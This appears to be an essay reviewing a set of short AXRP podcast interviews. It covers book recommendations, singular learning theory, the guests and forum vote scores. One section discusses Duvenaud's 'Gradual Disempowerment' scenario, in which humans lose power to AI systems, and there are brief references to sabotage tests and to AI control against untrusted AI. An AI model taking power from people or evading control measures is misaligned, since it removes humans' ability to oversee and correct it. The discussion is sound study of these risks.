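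Filan objected that people also want to understand the world and have meaningful relationships. Lehman agreed, but said it takes discipline to hold on to those aims when so much technology is competing for your attention. So the conflict is between what people choose in the moment and what they would choose on reflection, and a system that learns only from clicks mostly learns what they choose in the moment. Lehman saw a similar limit in the usual way of training chatbots, which relies on people comparing pairs of answers, though he admitted he had no great ideas for replacing it.

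He had tried to do better with book recommendations. The website Goodreads has years of ratings and reviews from some readers, who sometimes explain how a book affected them. Lehman hoped to use this data to recommend books that would help a person develop. But when he ranked books by the percentage of reviews that said the book had changed the reader's life, self-help books came out on top, including books by the motivational author Tony Robbins.

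Filan suggested that a book that changes your life is probably a self-help book, but that any given self-help book probably won't change your life. This would explain a ranking by the total number of such reviews, but Lehman used percentages, so self-help books didn't reach the top just because there are many of them or because they have many readers. Lehman's own explanation, that readers can mistake excitement about a new idea for a lasting change, fits better. A review written a few years later would be a better test.

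Filan asked how to tell whether a lasting change is good or bad. Lehman suggested that the system could predict how a book might affect you and let you decide, or help with a goal you had already chosen, such as learning to appreciate *Ulysses*. Filan thought the ideal would be a conversation with your future self. But Lehman, who had wanted to be an astronaut as a child, pointed out that his younger self might find his present life boring. You may approve of a change after going through it, even if refusing it would have been right by your earlier standards. Even with better predictions, readers would still need to decide whether their present or future judgement should count.

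Lehman and Amanda Ngo had written an essay calling for more detailed visions of AI that would improve people's wellbeing. Lehman told Filan that they had set aside the market pressures that might make these visions hard to achieve.

### Losing power to aligned AI

Those pressures are central to Duvenaud's worry about society after AGI, which he discussed in the same episode as the sabotage tests. By the time the episode came out, he had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence through small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. People have some direct control over the economy, culture and the state because they can vote and choose what to buy. These systems also tend to serve people because they depend on people to function, and AI could end that dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared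 as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year.

Duvenaud went through it step by step in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. They assumed that alignment had succeeded and that AI systems faithfully followed the goals of whoever ran them.

People would first lose their jobs. Economists often reply that there is always more work to do, and that people can earn something by specialising in whatever they are least bad at, even if machines are better at everything. Duvenaud accepted this in principle but said that employing people has its own costs. If a worker produces $5 of value an hour, but explaining the job and fixing her mistakes costs $6, the company loses money even if she works for nothing. Companies that kept people on out of kindness would struggle to compete. Once machines perform surgery more safely than people do,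 he said, a hospital that still uses human surgeons will look irresponsible.

The state would then have less reason to look after its citizens. Duvenaud thinks Western governments have treated people well for the past two or three centuries mainly because free, self-directed people made their countries grow. The paper compares a future AI-run economy to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Many of these are undemocratic, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one. This suggests strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't need its people's taxes, though the example is only partly reassuring because Norway still needs its people to work.

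Duvenaud's claims about culture are harder to assess. In the past, he said, groups with harmful customs tended to die out or adopt better ones. His example was the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he described as rejecting violence and sex. This pressure is weaker now that people are richer and share more of a global culture. AI systems will also produce culture and pass it on to each other, so ideas could spread without being good for people, or even appealing to them. Wiblin thought this was probably the most original part of the paper but also the hardest to understand.

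Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the three systems would correct one another, for example through voters making the government share out the profits of AI. Their reason is that economic power influences both politics and culture.

Wiblin objected that if everyone had an AI that was really on their side, it would warn them about all this and tell them how to vote. Duvenaud called this the biggest reason for hope but had two doubts. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate to stop it, as many did before the First World War. Governments also might not let citizens have AI that would help them organise a really effective protest, so the public could end up with a restricted version.

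The point about cooperation is stronger because it applies even if every AI is loyal to its user. If a government keeps the best AI for itself, the result is closer to an ordinary seizure of power, in which somebody does get what they want. Duvenaud seems to expect a mixture. He told Wiblin that people's control over the state would most likely weaken gradually before something faster happened, such as a coup.

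A critique published in August 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*, observes that gradual scenarios like this one assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is a strong assumption, because mass unemployment could lead voters to demand strict limits on AI while they still had the power to get them. Duvenaud would presumably reply that countries with such limits would fall behind. A lot therefore depends on whether governments could agree to impose them together.

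In a comment on a forum post by Kulveit (2025), Matthew Barnett suggested that a peaceful loss of power could be good from an impartial point of view. He noted that the aristocracy lost influence in the Industrial Revolution and that few people regret it. Duvenaud uses the same history as a warning. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, he said that English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. That wealth and power went to other people, but if they went to AI systems this time, Barnett's conclusion would depend on whether those systems' lives had value and on how they treated the humans who could no longer earn a living.

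In online replies to critics, Duvenaud acknowledged that one had raised an obvious objection that the paper didn't directly address, and said he wanted to hear more about giving people personal AI representatives. Later work has looked for earlier signs of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could start to drift from what people want while humans are still doing part of it.

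In 2025 Duvenaud helped run a workshop on life after AGI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports his view afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests would still be respected. He also said that thinking in the area was undeveloped, so the lack of a good answer may be partly because few people have looked for one.

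## Who the guests were, and what the short format gained and lost

A twenty-minute interview is less demanding for a guest than a two-hour one, so the short episodes might have been a way to bring in researchers near the start of their careers. Three of the nine guests fit that description. Jenner was in the third year of his PhD. Chan was a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI and a PhD student at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and expected to defend his thesis within months. Jin was finishing a joint PhD at the Max Planck Institute in Germany and ETH in Switzerland, and would become an assistant professor at the University of Toronto the next year. She was hardly a beginner, though. She has now written over 80 papers, according to the University of Toronto's *Zhijing Jin*.

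Hoogland and Garriga-Alonso were a little further along in their careers. Hoogland was running Timaeus, though he had been a research assistant at Cambridge as recently as mid-2023. Manifold's *AI DOOM*, a later interview, calls him one of the "leading young minds" in AI safety. Garriga-Alonso had a Cambridge PhD and had worked on interpretability at another nonprofit, Redwood Research, according to FAR.AI.

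The other four were not newcomers. Lehman told Filan that he had worked in machine learning for ten or twelve years, including at Uber AI and OpenAI, and had co-written the book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Duvenaud was a computer science professor at Toronto. Aguirre is a physics professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Anthony Aguirre*. Hashim was Tarbell's grants director and journalist in residence, not a researcher.

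Filan had interviewed students long before the workshop. His first guest, Gleave, was a PhD student at the time, as were three of the five guests on episodes 21 to 25 in 2023 (Stephen Casper, Quintin Pope and Caspar Oesterheld). The ten full-length episodes just before the workshop had fewer students. Of their eleven guests, Scott Emmons was a PhD student at CHAI, Peter Hase had just finished his PhD, and most of the others ran organisations or held university posts.

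The share of students was higher than in the months before, but not higher than in 2023, and these samples are tiny. The short episodes didn't open the show to early-career researchers, and the students on them got much less time than Casper or Pope had. Filan's list of episodes shows no full-length interview with any of the nine guests, before or since.

### Subjects

The short episodes did more to widen the range of subjects. Filan had already covered most of the research topics on AXRP, including interpretability with Neel Nanda and Casper, cooperation between AI systems with Oesterheld, governance with Elizabeth Seger, and dangerous-capability tests with Beth Barnes. But he describes the show as conversations with researchers about their research, and Hashim's episode was neither with a researcher nor about research. It is the only one on the list about journalism.

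Aguirre's episode was also unusual, because Filan mostly asked him about his institute rather than a piece of research. Earlier guests had run organisations too, such as Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI, but the title of Sevilla's episode is about forecasting. Lehman's subject was far from the usual ones, as Filan acknowledges at the start of the episode description: "Typically this podcast talks about how to avert destruction from AI."

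Filan seems to have been less strict with some guests about the show's focus on existential risk. He reminded Jenner of the podcast's name and asked whether the chess research was relevant to existential risk or "just an academic curiosity". He never asked Lehman or Hashim that question. A short episode on AI newsletters took little time to try, whereas two hours would have been harder to justify. Filan hasn't returned to journalism since. Three later full-length episodes, on AI rights, AI-enabled coups and AI property rights, are closer to Duvenaud's worries about society after AGI, though Filan might well have recorded them anyway.

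### Guests from one event

FAR.AI had invited all nine guests to the same workshop, so it's hard to tell the effects of the short format from those of the venue. A journalist and a physicist who runs a policy organisation may have appeared on the show because they were at the workshop and had half an hour free. If Filan had recorded twenty-minute interviews online with anyone he liked, he might have chosen quite different people.

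Some guests had close ties to Filan or to the workshop's organiser, FAR.AI. Garriga-Alonso worked for FAR.AI, and its head, Gleave, co-wrote *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) with him. Jenner came from Filan's old research group. Filan had known Hoogland since a conference where Hoogland told him about a "weird math theory" and Filan replied, "Follow your dreams." Filan later took a week off to attend lectures on the theory. The show notes for Hoogland's episode link to FAR.AI's website, X account and YouTube channel, but nothing suggests that FAR.AI had any say in the interviews.

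The main drawback of choosing guests this way is that none of them doubted the premise. Hashim described journalists who think talk of AGI is marketing, but none of the guests held that view. The full-length show draws its guests from much the same circle, though it has included people such as Pope, who has publicly criticised some common arguments for AI risk.

### Eighteen minutes and two and a half hours

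Singular learning theory is the best subject for judging the short format, because Filan covered it in both a short episode and a long one. Murfet, the guest on episode 31, is at the University of Melbourne and works closely with Hoogland. *Embryology of AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's joint interview with them, introduces both as founders of Timaeus. The two AXRP episodes therefore differ much more in length and date than in point of view.

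According to the timestamps in AXRP's *31* (2024), Murfet and Filan spent the first fifteen and a half minutes on what the theory is, nearly as long as Hoogland's whole interview. A neural network's parameters can change without changing its predictions, contrary to an assumption of classical statistics. For example, with a common type of neuron, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. In *31*, Murfet calls symmetries like this one boring because they exist whatever the network has learned. He is interested in how some solutions leave more freedom than others. In his example, a solution whose loss is a sum of ten squares has a learning coefficient, λ, of 5, while one that uses only eight of the ten variables leaves two directions free and has a λ of 4.

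Hoogland didn't explain why learning should favour a low coefficient. Murfet did. In Bayesian learning, the probability of a region of solutions after n data points depends on

nL + λ log n

plus smaller terms, where L is the loss in that region. The lower the total, the more probable the region. Suppose the solution with λ = 5 has a loss 0.01 lower than the one with λ = 4. With 100 data points, its better accuracy saves 1 on the first term, but its complexity costs an extra 4.6 on the second, so the simpler solution wins. With 1,000 data points, it saves 10 and costs 6.9, and the more complex solution takes over. Murfet's name for a switch like this is a phase transition.

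Filan had time to ask whether any of this happens in practice. He pointed out that the loss of a large language model falls during training with no obvious jumps. Murfet said his group had found four or five stages in the training of a model with three million parameters, mostly invisible in the loss. Filan objected that they were "a little bit visible". Murfet agreed, but said that without the other measurements, interpreting those bumps would have felt like reading tea leaves. He suggested that a large model learns many things at once, so the total loss keeps falling while one ability is stuck, because the model is still memorising the names of US presidents. He admitted that nobody knew whether phase transitions mattered in very large models.

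They also spent over nine minutes on whether anyone can measure the coefficient accurately. Researchers have to estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones. They had checked these estimates on networks with up to 100 million parameters, but only on simplified networks for which mathematicians know the correct value. For language models, Murfet said, they had "basically no idea" whether the values were accurate, and he trusted changes in the estimate more than its absolute size.

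Hoogland told Filan only that the coefficient is "something you can measure". Murfet's caution matters more for some of Hoogland's results than for others. The evidence that information moved from one layer to another came from changes in the coefficient during training, which is the safer use. The link with memorisation relies on comparing the coefficients of different attention heads. The heads would still be ranked correctly if every estimate were wrong by the same factor, but someone who had heard only the short episode wouldn't know that the estimates needed checking.

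The short interview with Hoogland also left out an objection to the whole programme. Filan had asked Murfet whether a better theory of deep learning might help people build dangerous AI as much as it helped them make AI safe, and they discussed this for more than thirteen minutes. Murfet said he was very uncertain. He thought extra theory would probably matter more for safety, because AI had advanced with almost no theory, but he would have to think again if progress stalled and a theoretical insight could restart it. In October, Hoogland said that Timaeus wanted to apply its tools to the most advanced models as quickly as possible and eventually hand techniques to the companies that build them. The objection was at least as relevant to that plan.

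Hoogland's episode reported new results on work that Murfet had described in May, in episode 31. Murfet had said his group was working on measuring the coefficient of a single attention head, and guessed that this would reveal when the head was developing. By October, Hoogland could report that the method worked on small models and had helped his team find the multigram circuit. He also mentioned results, not yet published, on another memorisation task. This was an efficient update for listeners who knew episode 31, but others got only a definition of the refined coefficient that lasted less than a minute.

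Other guests also brought unfinished work, including Jenner's test with two routes to checkmate and Chan's paper on agent infrastructure. Jenner's interview lost the least by being short, because it stayed on one paper and Filan had time to question the evidence. Filan and his guests had less to draw on when he moved away from the guest's own work. He compared Chan's ideas to AI control, Redwood Research's work on stopping an untrusted AI from doing harm. Filan had published a full-length interview on AI control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt that spring, but when Chan said he wasn't fully up to date on it and asked whether Filan was, Filan said no and apologised for not having been productive enough at the workshop.

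Duvenaud's 2025 interview with Wiblin is a rougher comparison. Its opening overview of how people might lose power, with the main objections, takes about seventeen and a half minutes, only a few minutes less than Filan's entire interview, which also covered sabotage tests. With Wiblin, Duvenaud had time to fill in steps. For example, he argued that if people's only income came from the state, campaigning for a bigger payment would be the only way to get ahead, and many would become full-time activists. That would make politics less stable and give governments a reason to weaken their citizens' influence. He also explained why giving everyone a loyal AI might not fix a bad market. Someone who makes educational videos will still lose viewers to clickbait, however good the AI's advice is. Wiblin also had the advantage of interviewing Duvenaud after *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, so he could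 raise its critics' objections.

### Votes and comments

Filan also posts his transcripts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write and readers vote on posts. The scores below are from 13 January 2026.

| Episode | Guest | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Daniel Murfet | 72 | 4 |
| 36 | Adam Shai and Paul Riechers | 25 | 0 |
| 37 | Jaime Sevilla | 21 | 3 |
| 38.0 | Zhijing Jin | 14 | 0 |
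| 38.1 | Alan Chan | 12 | 0 |
| 38.2 | Jesse Hoogland | 34 | 0 |
| 39 | Evan Hubinger | 41 | 0 |
| 38.3 | Erik Jenner | 20 | 0 |
| 38.4 | Shakeel Hashim | 11 | 0 |
| 38.5 | Adrià Garriga-Alonso | 9 | 0 |
| 38.6 | Joel Lehman | 10 | 0 |
| 38.7 | Anthony Aguirre | 10 | 0 |
| 38.8 | David Duvenaud | 13 | 0 |

The short episodes have a median forum score of 12, compared with 22 for the ten full-length episodes before them and 17 for the eight from 40 to 47. So readers liked the short ones somewhat less, but the subject may matter more than the length. Murfet's episode has the highest score of any AXRP episode on the forum, and Hoogland's short episode on the same theory scored higher than all eight later full-length ones. Four of those eight scored between 11 and 13, about the same as a typical short episode.

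The lack of comments means even less, since seven of the ten full-length episodes before the workshop had none either. The pattern is similar on the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for researchers that shares posts with LessWrong. In May 2026, the short episodes had scores there of between 5 and 20, with Hoogland's again the highest, while episodes 36, 37 and 39 had 14, 11 and 25.

A few votes can move scores this low, and LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of established users. Voters may also have read the transcript without playing the episode. There are no public download figures to compare with the scores, and the Hashim episode's score of 11 doesn't show how many journalists listened.
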